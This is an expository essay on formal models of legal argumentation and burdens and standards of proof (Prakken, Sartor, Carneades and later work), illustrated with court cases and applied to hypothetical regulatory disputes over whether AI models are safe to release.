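The first option gives the adjudicator more freedom than a Dutch civil judge has. Prakken (2008) explains in *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes*, which applies the model to a lawsuit about a tent, that such a judge must accept undisputed claims. This freedom is useful in safety disputes because a challenger may overlook a false sentence in a long safety case. It is less clear how the adjudicator may treat express concessions, because Prakken assumes that "most rules" of the framework still hold in the decision phase but doesn't list them. If R5 is among them, the adjudicator cannot attack a premise that the other side has conceded.

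R3 does not apply in this phase, so adjudicators may reply to their own moves. This lets them write decisions of the form "in general $p$ holds in such cases, but here there is an exception". They can also answer an adversary's open "why" with an argument of their own. When the adjudicator terminates for the second time, the current winner wins the dispute.

### The 500-euro contract dispute

Prakken's main example is an imaginary lawsuit over an unpaid bill. The table lists every move except the passes. The last column shows who is ahead after each move, according to the definition of in and out.

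| Move | Player | Replies to | Content | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff | – | The defendant owes me 500 euros | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Defendant | 1 | Why? | Defendant |
| 3 | Plaintiff | 2 | We had a valid sales contract, I delivered, and she did not pay | Plaintiff |
| 4, 5 | Defendant | 3 | Concedes the delivery and the non-payment | Plaintiff |
| 6 | Defendant | 3 | Why was there a contract? | Defendant |
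| 7 | Plaintiff | 6 | We both signed this document | Plaintiff |
| 8 | Defendant | 7 | Why is that my signature? | Defendant |
| 9 | Plaintiff | 8 | Why is it not? | Plaintiff |
| 10 | Adjudicator | 9 | Burden: the plaintiff must show that it is hers | Defendant |
| 11 | Plaintiff | 8 | It looks like three signatures known to be hers | Plaintiff |
| 12 | Defendant | 11 | It does not look like this other signature of mine | Defendant |
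| 13 | Defendant | 7 | I was insane when I agreed, so the document makes no contract | Defendant |
| 14 | Plaintiff | 13 | Why were you insane? | Defendant |
| 15 | Defendant | 14 | This court document declares me insane | Defendant |
| 16 | Plaintiff | 15 | Why is that a court document? | Defendant |
| 17 | Adjudicator | 16 | Burden: the plaintiff must show that it is not | Defendant |
| 18 | Plaintiff | 15 | A lab report says that it is forged | Defendant |
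| 19 | Adjudicator | 18 | Illegal: the report came too late | Defendant |
| 20 | Plaintiff | 13 | Her insanity does not count, because I could not have known of it | Defendant |
| 21 | Defendant | 20 | Why could you not have known? | Defendant |
| 22 | Plaintiff | 21 | She looked normal all the time | Defendant |
| 23 | Adjudicator | – | Terminates the pleadings | Defendant |
| 24 | Adjudicator | 12 | The plaintiff's evidence about the signature is stronger | Plaintiff |
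| 25 | Adjudicator | 22 | Looking normal is not enough, because he could have checked the court's register | Defendant |
| 26 | Adjudicator | – | Terminates the decision phase | Defendant |

The two burden rulings answer similar questions in opposite ways. Someone who relies on a signature under an ordinary document must prove it genuine if the other side disputes it. But a paper that looks like a court document counts as one until someone proves otherwise. The plaintiff had only asked a question about the court document, but under the ruling he must produce evidence of forgery.

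The lead changes twice in the decision phase. At the end of the pleadings, the plaintiff is behind because he has not answered the defendant's comparison with her other signature. The adjudicator finds the plaintiff's evidence more convincing, which defeats her comparison and puts him ahead. The adjudicator then undercuts the plaintiff's claim that he could not have known of her insanity. Her insanity defence now stands, so the document no longer establishes a contract and he loses.

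The defendant never mentioned the court's register. It first appears after the pleadings have closed, so the plaintiff cannot respond, for example by arguing that the register was not open to the public. The argument that decides the case is therefore the only argument about insanity that neither party could test.

### How the late lab report changes the result

The lab report was the plaintiff's only evidence against the court document. If it had stayed in the record and every other move had been the same, he would have won:

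| Move | Report excluded | Report admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 18: the document is forged | Out | In |
| 15: the document proves insanity | In | Out |
| 14: why were you insane? | Out | In |
| 13: insanity invalidates the contract | In | Out |
| 7: the signed document makes a contract | Out | In |
| 1: the defendant owes 500 euros | Out | In |

The adjudicator's point about the register would no longer have mattered. Without the court document, nothing would have supported the claim that the defendant was insane, so it would have made no difference whether the plaintiff could have known.

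Prakken makes the same point in terms of the logic. Together, the arguments the parties put forward contain a winning strategy for the plaintiff, but without the lab report they contain one for the defendant. This does not show that the plaintiff deserved to win, because the defendant never had to answer the report. If the adjudicator had admitted it, the defendant might have shown that the laboratory was careless.

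A deadline for evidence is reasonable in a dispute over 500 euros, but the same rule could make a regulator ignore a late test showing that a model is dangerous. In safety disputes, the rule could instead let the regulator admit late evidence of serious danger and give the other side extra time to answer.

### A problem with the turn-taking rule

The example also breaks rule T4. The plaintiff is behind from move 12 until the end of the pleadings, because the defendant's argument about the signature remains unanswered. So the turn should go back to the plaintiff whenever the adjudicator passes, but the defendant speaks at moves 15 and 21.

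Strict application of T4 could have reversed the result. After asking why the defendant was insane, the plaintiff could have said nothing more about the signature. He would have stayed behind and kept the turn, so she could not have produced the court document. If the adjudicator had then ended the pleadings and ranked the signature evidence as before, her insanity defence would have failed for lack of support and the plaintiff would have won. A party could therefore gain by leaving an attack unanswered. Simple alternation of turns would remove this incentive.

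### What Prakken proved, and for whom

An outcome read off a tree of replies is useful only if it matches what the arguments actually support. For two players, Prakken proved that it does, under certain conditions. Call an argument *defended* if none of its premises faces an unanswered challenge and its player has not retracted any part of it. Then, for a finite dialogue that contains no surrenders and is logically completed:

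$$\text{the proponent is winning} \iff \text{the defended arguments justify the topic.}$$

More exactly, the right-hand side takes into account every argument anyone could build from the premises of the defended arguments. A dialogue is *logically completed* if the players have made every relevant counterargument they could build from premises already stated.

That condition is demanding. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because testers could not get it to do anything dangerous. A challenger replies that outside researchers did. The developer answers that those researchers had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) and the testers had not. If nobody says more, the developer is winning. But the developer's answer also provides an objection to its first argument, because the testers' failure shows little if they never tried fine-tuning. The challenger missed that objection,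 so the tree gives the wrong result.

The theorem excludes surrenders because people sometimes concede or retract things when logic does not require it. The contract dispute contains two concessions, so the theorem as stated would not cover it even without the adjudicator.

Prakken left open whether a similar result holds for three players. In the contract dispute, the outcome matches the logic once the excluded report is set aside, but that is one example. A general proof would have to cover illegal moves, burden rulings and a decision phase that, as he acknowledges, does not technically fit the two-player framework. Until someone proves this, a regulator cannot assume that following the rules will always produce the decision that the admitted arguments support.

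The model also requires every argument to be complete, and real arguments seldom are. If a safety case left out the reasoning between its evidence and its claim, someone would have to add that reasoning before the case could be entered. Each reply has a single target, so a party who disputes a premise used in five arguments has to dispute it five times. Prakken ran into both difficulties with the tent lawsuit and concluded that such systems are better for analysing disputes than for regulating them.

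### Reasons for rulings, and arguments about them

In the story behind the contract dispute, the judge cites a legal rule for each ruling, but the formal version cannot express these reasons. "Burden(signed, plaintiff)" records who must prove what but not why, and "illegal 18" omits the deadline. The parties also cannot argue about whether a move is legal, and on burdens they can only return a question and wait. A developer told to prove that its model is not autonomous would get no explanation and would have had no chance to object.

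As a remedy, Prakken suggests replacing the bare rulings with arguments, such as "move 18 is illegal since it arrived after the deadline". Either adversary could make such an argument, and the other could attack it. The adjudicator would then decide the procedural question like any other, and the ruling would still be final. The parties would have to settle that question before returning to the main dispute, so each level might need its own pleadings and decision phases. Prakken thought the extension straightforward but did not work it out in the 2008 paper.

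Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005) had already developed part of this in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, which extends a persuasion protocol so that the parties can dispute who has to prove what. They argue that such disputes are often implicitly about the exact form of a rule. For example, "a developer may release a model if it is safe" and "a developer may release a model unless it is dangerous" sound alike, but the first suggests that the developer must prove safety and the second that the challenger must prove danger. Because their protocol is for persuasion, it has no adjudicator to settle such disputes.

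Fouqueré and Quatrini (2013), in *Argumentation and Inference*, give a later analysis of the contract dispute that does record the judge's reasons. They use ludics, a logic that takes interaction between two sides as its basic notion. Their model has only two players and represents each of the judge's rulings as a forced move by one of the adversaries. The ruling on the signature appears as a move by the defendant, which introduces the legal rule about signatures and the fact that the contract is an ordinary document. Both adversaries are then committed to that rule and that fact. The final decision closes every line of argument still open to the plaintiff, whose only remaining move ends the dialogue and makes him the loser.

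This puts the reasons on the record but still does not let the parties contest them, because Fouqueré and Quatrini treat the fact about the document as beyond debate. It also drops the separate third player, whose powers and duties Prakken's rules made explicit.

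## Who must prove what: three burdens of proof

A burden ruling in Prakken's three-player model requires a party to offer some evidence, but it does not settle who loses if the other side then offers equally good evidence. Lawyers separate the duty to offer evidence, called the burden of production, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses such a tie. Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish both from the tactical burden, the need to reply because one would probably lose if the dispute ended now.

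| | Production | Persuasion | Tactical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the party must do | Offer enough evidence to raise the issue | Prove the statement to the required standard | Improve its position |
| Who assigns it | The law | The law | Nobody |
| Who checks it, and when | The judge, during the proceedings | Whoever decides the facts, at the end | The party itself, at every stage |
| Can it shift? | No, and it lapses once met | No | Yes, any number of times |
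| Price of failure | Loses the issue without further weighing | Loses the issue if the decider is in doubt | Will probably lose |

The burden of production has a low threshold. Under one common formula, the evidence must be strong enough that reasonable people could disagree about the issue. To meet the burden of persuasion, a party must convince the decider that the statement is true. A party can fail to do this even if the decider is not convinced that the statement is false.

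### Murder and self-defence

In many disputes, the same party has both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. In a murder trial where the accused pleads self-defence, the two burdens are split on that issue. The prosecution has both burdens for the killing and the intent. It cannot be expected to anticipate every possible defence, so the accused has to produce evidence of self-defence. Once she has produced some evidence, the prosecution has to prove that she did not act in self-defence, because a court may not convict while there is reasonable doubt.

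Prakken and Sartor follow such a trial through four stages:

| New evidence | Who would probably win if the trial stopped here | Who has the tactical burden |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecution proves killing and intent | Prosecution | Defence |
| A witness says the victim threatened the accused with a knife | Defence | Prosecution |
| Another witness says the accused had time to run away | Prosecution | Defence |
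| That witness turns out to be a friend of the victim | Defence | Prosecution |

The tactical burden shifts between the parties at every stage, while the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution. The accused's burden of production ends with the testimony about the knife. Prakken and Sartor think that lawyers who would say the burden of production then shifts to the prosecution are confusing it with the tactical burden.

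If the judge had found the testimony about the knife too weak to raise the issue, the jury would never have considered self-defence. The logic represents such a ruling as an argument that defeats the accused's argument, and the procedure doesn't allow anyone to answer the ruling.

The tactical burden is heavier for the party that also has the burden of persuasion. To be winning again, the prosecution has to remove the doubt about self-defence, while the accused only has to restore it.

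In civil cases, the party who has the burden of production on an issue usually also has the burden of persuasion. A plaintiff who relies on a contract must prove that he made an offer and that the defendant accepted it. If she replies that she was insane at the time, she must prove it, because insanity is an exception to a legal rule, and she loses on that point if the evidence is balanced. If two witnesses say that they heard her accept, she may reply that they are unreliable. That is an exception only to the everyday assumption that two witnesses who agree are usually right, so the plaintiff still has to prove acceptance and the defendant only needs to cast doubt on it.

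The dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the same distinction. An adjudicator could treat the model's autonomy as a condition of the duty to add safeguards, in which case the accuser would have to prove it. The adjudicator could instead treat a lack of autonomy as an exception to that duty, which OpenAI would have to prove. The burdens could also be divided as in a murder trial. OpenAI would then only have to raise the issue, for which its proxy tests would probably be enough, and the accuser would have to prove that the model was autonomous. If the evidence were evenly balanced, OpenAI would lose only if it had to prove the exception. The Midas Project assumed that OpenAI had this burden when it remarked that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy.

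Prakken and Sartor also describe a burden of claiming, under which the decider ignores any conclusion that the interested party did not put forward in time. Claiming something is different from producing evidence for it. For example, a suspect's account of a fight may suggest self-defence even if he never says he was defending himself. A regulator should probably not impose this burden on challengers, because it would then have to disregard signs of a danger that no challenger had mentioned, even if they appeared in a test log in the safety case.

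### Why a standard argument game puts the burden on one side

Logicians can test whether an argument is justified by imagining a debate between a proponent and an opponent, who draw on the same fixed body of information. The proponent states the argument, and the opponent replies with any argument that defeats it. The proponent must then *strictly* defeat the reply, which means defeating it without being defeated by it. The players continue in this way, and the proponent may not repeat an argument. A player who runs out of moves loses. The original argument is justified if the proponent has a winning strategy.

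Equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions defeat each other, but neither strictly defeats the other. The opponent can therefore succeed by raising a doubt, while the proponent has to remove every doubt. In effect, the proponent has the burden of persuasion on every point raised.

This gives the right result in the murder trial, where the prosecution has that burden throughout, but the wrong result in the contract case. Suppose the defendant supports her plea of insanity with a medical statement, and the plaintiff has evidence that the statement is not authentic. If this evidence is exactly as strong as the evidence for authenticity, the plaintiff cannot strictly defeat her argument, so he loses the game. In a Dutch or Italian court he would win, because she has to prove her insanity.

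Prakken identified this problem in 2001 and changed the game so that a player can be proponent for one statement and opponent for another. The game now needs an additional input, a list of the statements that each party has to prove. Write $b_\pi$ for the plaintiff's list and $b_\delta$ for the defendant's. In the contract case:

$$b_\pi = \{\text{offer},\ \text{acceptance}\}, \qquad b_\delta = \{\text{insanity}\}.$$

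The players swap roles whenever the current opponent argues for a statement on her own list. From then on, she must strictly defeat the other player's arguments, while he only needs to raise doubts.

| Move | Standard game | Game with changing roles |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff: there is a contract, because I made an offer and she accepted | Plaintiff is proponent | Plaintiff is proponent |
| Defendant: I was insane, according to this medical statement | Defendant is opponent | Defendant becomes proponent |
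| Plaintiff: this equally strong evidence suggests that the statement is not authentic | Not allowed, because it does not strictly defeat her argument | Allowed, because raising a doubt is enough |
| Result if nobody has any more evidence | Defendant wins | Plaintiff wins |

The same device would let a regulator give the developer the burden of proving that its tests were sound and the challenger the burden of proving that somebody had leaked the model. Under the standard game, whichever party was the proponent would have to prove everything.

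The repair has a theoretical drawback. Most logics of defeasible argument can use a standard method, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, to work out which arguments are acceptable from a diagram of which arguments defeat which. Prakken and Sartor (2011), in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, report that nobody had found a way to apply it to the game with changing roles. They propose building the burden into the definition of defeat instead, which makes Dung's method usable again. An argument for insanity would then defeat an argument against it only if it were stronger by the margin that the standard of proof requires. The argument against insanity would defeat the argument for it unless it were weaker by that margin. They left to future work how a burden on one statement determines the burdens on the statements that support or attack it.

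### Arguments about the burden

The lists $b_\pi$ and $b_\delta$ must be set somehow, and the parties may disagree about them. The 2005 protocol of Prakken and colleagues has no adjudicator to settle this. A party who is asked for proof can respond by demanding proof of the opposite, which can start an argument about who has to go first. This dispute is probably about the burden of production, because it determines who must give an argument next, not who loses when both have given good ones.

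In *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, Prakken and Sartor (2007) model disputes about who bears that burden. They add statements of the form $\text{burden}(p, \varphi)$, meaning that party $p$ has to prove $\varphi$. A party can argue for such a statement like any other, and the other party can attack the argument. Fixed rules keep the results consistent. For example, if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, the challenger cannot also have to prove that it is dangerous.

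In this version, each player announces a role with every argument. A player who chooses to be opponent only needs to raise a doubt, but the other side can reply that the first player has the burden of persuasion on the point. If that reply succeeds, raising a doubt is not enough.

Suppose the parties have equally strong arguments about whether a test was valid, and each claims to be the opponent. If both could repeat themselves, the game would never end, so the rules forbid the plaintiff from repeating himself. He must instead argue, as proponent, that the defendant has the burden of persuasion. If the arguments about the burden are also balanced, he loses. A plaintiff therefore has the burden of persuasion for his main claim unless he can justify a different allocation. The parties can also argue about who has the burden in the argument over allocation, and so on.

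Prakken and Sartor prove that this game is equivalent to the 2001 game in the sense that, if all the justified burden statements are entered as the fixed lists $b_\pi$ and $b_\delta$, the 2001 game justifies exactly the same arguments. They present this game as a way to compute what follows from a body of information, not as a model of how people argue in court. It has no adjudicator.

An Italian dispute shows that the allocation of the burden of proof can decide a case. Under a 1909 statute, archaeological objects found in Italy since then belong to the state, but objects found earlier can be private property. The authorities found Mr L. with such objects and prosecuted him for archaeological theft. He said they had been dug up before 1909 and that he had inherited them. The judge found that "absolute uncertainty remained concerning the time of the unearthing" and acquitted him. The state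 then sued him in the civil courts for the same objects and won at all three levels.

In Prakken and Sartor's reconstruction, the parties make the same arguments about the date in both cases. The state relies on the presumption that archaeological objects were not private property before 1909, and argues that whoever possesses them has to prove otherwise. In the criminal case, L. answers that an accused person can never have to prove a fact that would prevent his conviction. This principle is constitutional, so it prevails over ordinary law. In the civil case, he cannot give that answer because nobody is trying to convict him, so he has to prove the early date, which he cannot do.

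A regulator could make a similar pair of consistent decisions about an AI model. It might refuse permission to release the model because the developer had not proved it safe, and decline to fine the developer because nobody had proved it dangerous.

Prakken and Sartor's other case, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2005, is closer to a dispute between a developer and an outside challenger. The parents of a disabled child wanted their school district to pay for a private school, on the ground that the education plan it had offered was inappropriate. The statute did not say who had to prove this. The district argued that the burden lay with the parents, as the party seeking relief. The parents had two replies:

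- Facts that are mainly within one party's knowledge should be for that party to prove. The Court rejected this because the statute gave parents rights to obtain the relevant information.
- If schools had to prove that their plans were appropriate, they would put more resources into them. The Court accepted that this might happen, but said it would also increase administrative and litigation costs, which the legislature had repeatedly amended the statute to reduce.

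The Court placed the burden of persuasion on the parents. Its answer to their first argument would not help a developer whose challenger had no right to see the internal test results. A regulator that wanted challengers to bear this burden would therefore need to give them access to the evidence. The Court's second answer also applies poorly to AI safety cases, since litigation costs matter less when the alternative might be a catastrophe.

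Prakken and Sartor could not reconstruct the part of the case about the education plan's quality because the court reports contained too little detail on it. They used placeholders for each side's reasons, so their reconstruction tests only the argument about the burden of proof.

### Labelling arguments in two stages

Calegari and Sartor (2020) replace the game with a calculation on a graph of arguments. In the first stage they ignore burdens and give each argument one of three labels:

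- Accepted, if every argument that attacks it is rejected.
- Rejected, if at least one argument that attacks it is accepted.
- Undecided, in every other case.

If there are several ways to label the arguments, the first stage uses the one with the fewest accepted arguments. In the second stage, accepted and rejected arguments keep their labels, and the burden of persuasion settles some of the undecided ones. Let $A$ be an undecided argument for $\varphi$, and call the arguments for $A$'s immediate premises its steps.

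- If there is a burden on $\varphi$, reject $A$ if any of its steps is not accepted, or if there is an argument for $\neg\varphi$ that is neither weaker than $A$ nor rejected. Otherwise accept $A$.
- If there is a burden on $\neg\varphi$, accept $A$ unless one of its steps is rejected or a stronger argument for $\neg\varphi$ is accepted. In those cases reject $A$.
- If there is no burden on either, accept $A$ if all its steps are accepted and every argument for $\neg\varphi$ that is not weaker is rejected. Reject $A$ if one of its steps is rejected or a stronger argument for $\neg\varphi$ is accepted. Otherwise leave $A$ undecided.

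Their example is a woman who shot and killed a robber in her house. She undoubtedly did so on purpose. She says he was threatening her with a gun, the prosecution says he was running away, and the evidence is balanced.

In the first stage, only the arguments for killing and intent are accepted. The two arguments about the threat attack each other, so both are undecided. The arguments about self-defence that rest on them are also undecided, as are the arguments about whether the killing was murder.

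For the second stage, the prosecution has to prove killing, intent and the absence of self-defence. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The argument that she did not act in self-defence has a burden, and its step, that there was no threat, is only undecided. Reject it.
2. The argument that she did act in self-defence benefits from that burden. Its step is undecided but not rejected, and no stronger argument against it is accepted. Accept it.
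3. The argument that the killing was not murder rests on self-defence, which is now accepted, and it outranks the argument for murder because exceptions prevail over the general rule. Accept it.
4. The argument for murder now faces a stronger argument that is accepted. Reject it.

The court therefore acquits her, although the two arguments about the threat are still undecided. Calegari and Sartor describe an optional further step, completion, which adjusts the labels so that they satisfy the first-stage rules again. After completion, if the court accepts that she acted in self-defence, it also accepts that the robber threatened her.

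Completion turns a failure to prove a claim into a finding that the claim is false, which could be unfair to someone who loses because of a burden of proof. In another example, a doctor cannot prove that she followed the medical guidelines, and completion leads to the finding that she did not. A regulator using this method on safety cases would do better to omit completion. It could then refuse a release because the developer had not shown that its tests were valid, without declaring them invalid.

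The method can also fail to produce a complete labelling when an argument with a burden leads to its own refutation. For example, a developer may have to prove that a test log is authentic when the log itself records that someone tampered with it. If the log is authentic, then the tampering it records took place and the log is not authentic, so the labels cannot all satisfy the rules.

Calegari and Sartor present their approach as an extension of Prakken and Sartor's, in which, they write, an argument with a burden of proof has to prevail over arguments for the opposite conclusion. Calegari and Sartor also require the argument's steps to be accepted, an idea they take from Carneades, an argumentation system by Gordon, Prakken and Walton. The prosecution's case against self-defence therefore fails if it rests on a witness who may be unreliable, even if nobody offers a better argument for self-defence.

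Prakken and Sartor's 2009 account already requires a justified argument to meet the burden of persuasion, and an argument with a seriously disputed step is not justified. Calegari and Sartor differ mainly in how they treat the argument that fails. In the standard logic it is merely defensible, so it can still prevent other arguments from being justified. Calegari and Sartor count it as rejected, so it can no longer block other arguments.

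### Inverted burdens

In the doctor's case, the patient who sues has to prove that the doctor is liable, which would ordinarily include proving that she was negligent. Under Italian law, however, he has to prove only the harm, and the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent. Prakken and Sartor (2011) call the patient's burden a default burden and the doctor's an inverted one.

A party that fails to meet a default burden on $\varphi$ merely leaves $\varphi$ unproven, but if it fails to meet an inverted burden, the court treats $\neg\varphi$ as established. So under an inverted burden, if the evidence about negligence is balanced, the court treats the doctor as negligent, and the patient can use that to prove his claim.

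The two-stage labelling produces this result because it evaluates the earlier steps of an argument first. It rejects the doctor's argument that she was not negligent, because she has a burden on that point and it is uncertain whether she followed the guidelines. It then rejects her argument that she is not liable, which depends on the first. No counterargument to the patient's argument for liability remains, so he wins even though he also has a burden. If only the doctor's burden is removed, the patient loses.

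A developer that wants permission to release a model would normally bear a default burden of proving that the model is safe. If the developer failed to meet that burden, the regulator would refuse permission but would not have to conclude that the model was dangerous. An inverted burden could arise if the state sought a penalty and the law required the developer to prove that its model was not autonomous. If the evidence were balanced, the adjudicator would have to treat the model as autonomous, and might then have to find that the developer had broken the law. That may be a fair way to allocate the risk of error between the parties.

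*The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021) presents a later version for systems that represent the inner steps of each argument. This version does everything in one stage. The burden affects which arguments defeat which. An argument with a burden defeats one for the opposite conclusion only if it is stronger, while an argument without a burden does so if it is not weaker. The burden also affects when an argument is rejected. An ordinary argument is rejected only if an accepted argument defeats it, but an argument with a burden is rejected even if the argument that defeats it is undecided.

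This changes the labels in the case of the robber:

| Argument | No burdens | 2020, two stages | 2020, with completion | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She killed him intentionally | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| He threatened her | Undecided | Undecided | Accepted | Undecided |
| She acted in self-defence | Undecided | Accepted | Accepted | Undecided |
| It was not murder | Undecided | Accepted | Accepted | Undecided |
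| It was murder | Undecided | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

All the versions with burdens lead to an acquittal. The 2021 version describes the acquittal best, because a court that acquits on the ground of reasonable doubt has not found that the accused acted in self-defence. The doctor's case changes in the same way under the 2021 version. Her argument that she was diligent is rejected and she is liable, but the argument that she was negligent stays undecided. This departs from Prakken and Sartor's analysis, in which the unmet burden establishes negligence. A regulator would have good reason to prefer the 2021 version, since it allows a decision without adding doubtful facts to the record.

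In these models, a statement either has a burden or does not. In *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation*, Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor allow any number of burden levels, so some arguments can have heavier burdens than others.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on AI systems that reason about law or make commitments mostly uses these distinctions without changing them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system deciding a civil case must be able to recognise that an issue is unproven and then apply the burden of proof. A system that guessed the more likely answer instead would undermine procedural justice. *PYTHEN* (2026), a Python framework for legal reasoning, lets programmers write conditions and exceptions separately, and this distinction usually determines the burdens in a civil case. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making the commitments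 of AI agents auditable, leaves the question of who bears the burden of proof to external adjudication.

Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) make a more fundamental proposal in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*. They object to another inequality in standard argument games, in which the proponent has to defend one consistent position while the opponent can raise objections that contradict each other. They call this "Master versus Ignoramus".

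In their example, Miss Scarlett denies being at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr Green says he saw her leave at the same moment by the east exit. Mrs White can testify that Mustard was with her and Professor Plum in the lounge all evening. Plum can testify that Green was with him and Mrs White in the study all evening. Miss Scarlett can therefore answer either accuser but not both, because the two answers contradict each other, so her denial fails under the usual rules. Andrews and colleagues call a position *tenable* if its proponent has a winning strategy against every consistent line of attack, even if she needs different answers for different attacks. Her denial is tenable because the two accusations also contradict each other, so no consistent attack can use both.

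Andrews and colleagues also vary how much the opponent has to do. In "Master versus Novice" the opponent has to be consistent but need not defend the objections against counterattack. In "Master versus Master" the opponent has to do both. They do not try to represent legal burdens or standards of proof, but their games differ on a point that a regulator would have to settle along with the burden of persuasion, which is whether challengers must defend their objections. Requiring challengers to defend every objection would discourage careless objections, but it could also exclude a well-founded doubt from someone who lacked the data to defend it.

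Tenability is a low standard, because a side can meet it with answers that cannot all be true together. At least one of Miss Scarlett's two answers must be false, since Plum and Mrs White cannot have spent the whole evening in both rooms. Tenability may be enough for an accused person, who only has to maintain a reasonable doubt. But a developer with the burden of proving that its model is safe should have to give answers that can all be true together.

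## How much proof is enough: standards and the weighing of arguments

The standard of proof determines how strong a case the party with the burden of persuasion needs to win. In Anglo-American civil cases, that party needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a case at least slightly stronger than the other side's. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers define these standards by how convinced the judge or jury should be, which doesn't specify what a computer program should calculate.

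Calegari and Sartor took one of their rules from Carneades, an argumentation system that provides a calculation. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, named the system after a Greek sceptic who thought that people could not be certain of anything but could still act on what seemed plausible after testing.

### How Carneades evaluates a statement

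Carneades is designed to work inside a dialogue game, so it has no rules of its own about who may speak or when. It computes which statements are acceptable, meaning that the arguments made so far would justify a decision to accept them. Each argument is either for or against a statement, and an argument for a statement is also an argument against its negation.

Arguments have three types of premise, which differ in who must produce evidence and when. The party making the argument must support an *ordinary premise* from the start, but must support an *assumption* only if someone questions it. An *exception* is a circumstance that would make the argument fail, and the other side must produce evidence for it.

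Suppose a challenger cites a biologist who says that an AI model could help a novice make a toxin. The challenger has to show that she is an expert in the field and that she said this. In Carneades, her credibility and the existence of evidence for her opinion are assumptions, so the developer can make the challenger support either one just by questioning it. But if the developer argues that she is unreliable or that other experts disagree, it has to produce evidence. Gordon and colleagues divide the burden of proof this way because it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there were none.

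Whether a premise holds also depends on what has happened in the dispute:

| Type of premise | Nobody has questioned the statement | Someone has questioned it | The adjudicator has accepted it | The adjudicator has rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds if the statement meets its standard | Holds if the statement meets its standard | Holds | Fails |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds if the statement meets its standard | Holds | Fails |
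| Exception | Holds unless the statement meets its standard | Holds unless the statement meets its standard | Fails | Holds |

An argument is applicable if all its premises hold. A statement is acceptable if the applicable arguments for and against it satisfy its standard of proof. Premises are statements too, so each has its own standard. The calculation starts with the premises that no further argument supports and works upwards. The 2007 model forbids circular chains of argument, and Gordon and colleagues prove that every statement can then be classified as acceptable or not.

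This first version ranked arguments without giving them numerical weights, and it had three standards. A statement met the lowest, "scintilla of evidence", if there was an applicable argument for it. It met "best argument" if one applicable argument for it outranked every applicable argument against it. It met "dialectical validity" if there was an applicable argument for it and none against it. Gordon and colleagues did not claim that any of these adequately modelled a legal standard.

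### The four standards

Gordon and Walton later added weights and defined standards with legal names in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010). An audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. For a given statement, $w_{\text{for}}$ is the weight of the strongest applicable argument for it, and $w_{\text{against}}$ is the weight of the strongest applicable argument against it, or 0 if there is none.

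- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the statement.
- Preponderance of the evidence: the statement meets the scintilla standard, and $w_{\text{for}} > w_{\text{against}}$.
- Clear and convincing evidence: the statement meets the preponderance standard, $w_{\text{for}} > \alpha$, and $w_{\text{for}} - w_{\text{against}} > \beta$.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the statement meets the clear and convincing standard, and $w_{\text{against}} < \gamma$.

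Here $\alpha$ is a minimum strength, $\beta$ is a minimum margin, and $\gamma$ is a maximum strength for the opposing case. Gordon and Walton leave the values of these thresholds to the rules of the particular dispute.

Suppose the strongest argument for a statement weighs 0.8 and the strongest against it weighs 0.3, with $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$.

| Standard | Test | Result |
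|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | There is an argument for the statement | Met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | $0.8 > 0.3$ | Met |
| Clear and convincing evidence | $0.8 > 0.6$ and $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5 > 0.4$ | Met |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | $0.3 < 0.2$ | Not met |

No further argument for the statement, even one with a weight of 1, could change the last result. The statement's supporters have to weaken the opposing argument, for example by undercutting it or disproving one of its premises. Under this standard, more favourable test results would not help a developer facing a fairly strong objection unless they answered the objection.

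The preponderance standard only compares the weights of the arguments on each side. An argument with a weight of 0.1 meets it if nobody offers an opposing argument, so a poorly supported claim can succeed because nobody examined it. The clear and convincing standard prevents this by also requiring a minimum weight. An unopposed argument with a weight of 0.5 would satisfy the margin of 0.4 but fall short of the required 0.6.

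### Standards that change during a dispute

The standard of proof for a statement can rise during a dispute. A party needs only a scintilla of evidence to meet the burden of production, and the standard for the burden of persuasion applies at the end. In the murder trial, self-defence starts as an exception. Once the accused has offered some evidence of it, the absence of self-defence becomes an ordinary premise in the 2010 model, and the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

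In their 2011 paper, Prakken and Sartor object that the prosecution then has to argue that she did not act in self-defence. In a real trial it could also discredit the only witness to the threat, which would remove her evidence of the threat without showing that there was none. They also object that Carneades assigns standards to statements regardless of who has the burden of proof, whereas the law first determines which party must prove a statement and then sets a standard for that statement alone.

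Under their own definition of defeat, the prosecution's argument against self-defence might have to outweigh the argument for it by more than 0.8. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the prosecution succeeds. With 0.7 and 0.3, the arguments defeat each other, so reasonable doubt remains and the prosecution fails. If the argument for self-defence is stronger by any margin, it wins outright.

### Weights that the system calculates

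In the model so far, somebody has to supply the weight of each argument. In *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, Gordon and Walton (2016) give each type of argument a weighing function that calculates the weight from what the parties have established. The function must give an argument a weight of 0 if someone has successfully undercut it.

Their example is choosing a car. The function weights each of the car's proven properties, such as price, speed and safety, by its importance and adds them up. An argument can therefore become stronger when one of its premises fails. If the argument describes a car as moderately safe and the evidence shows that it is very safe, the case for buying it becomes stronger.

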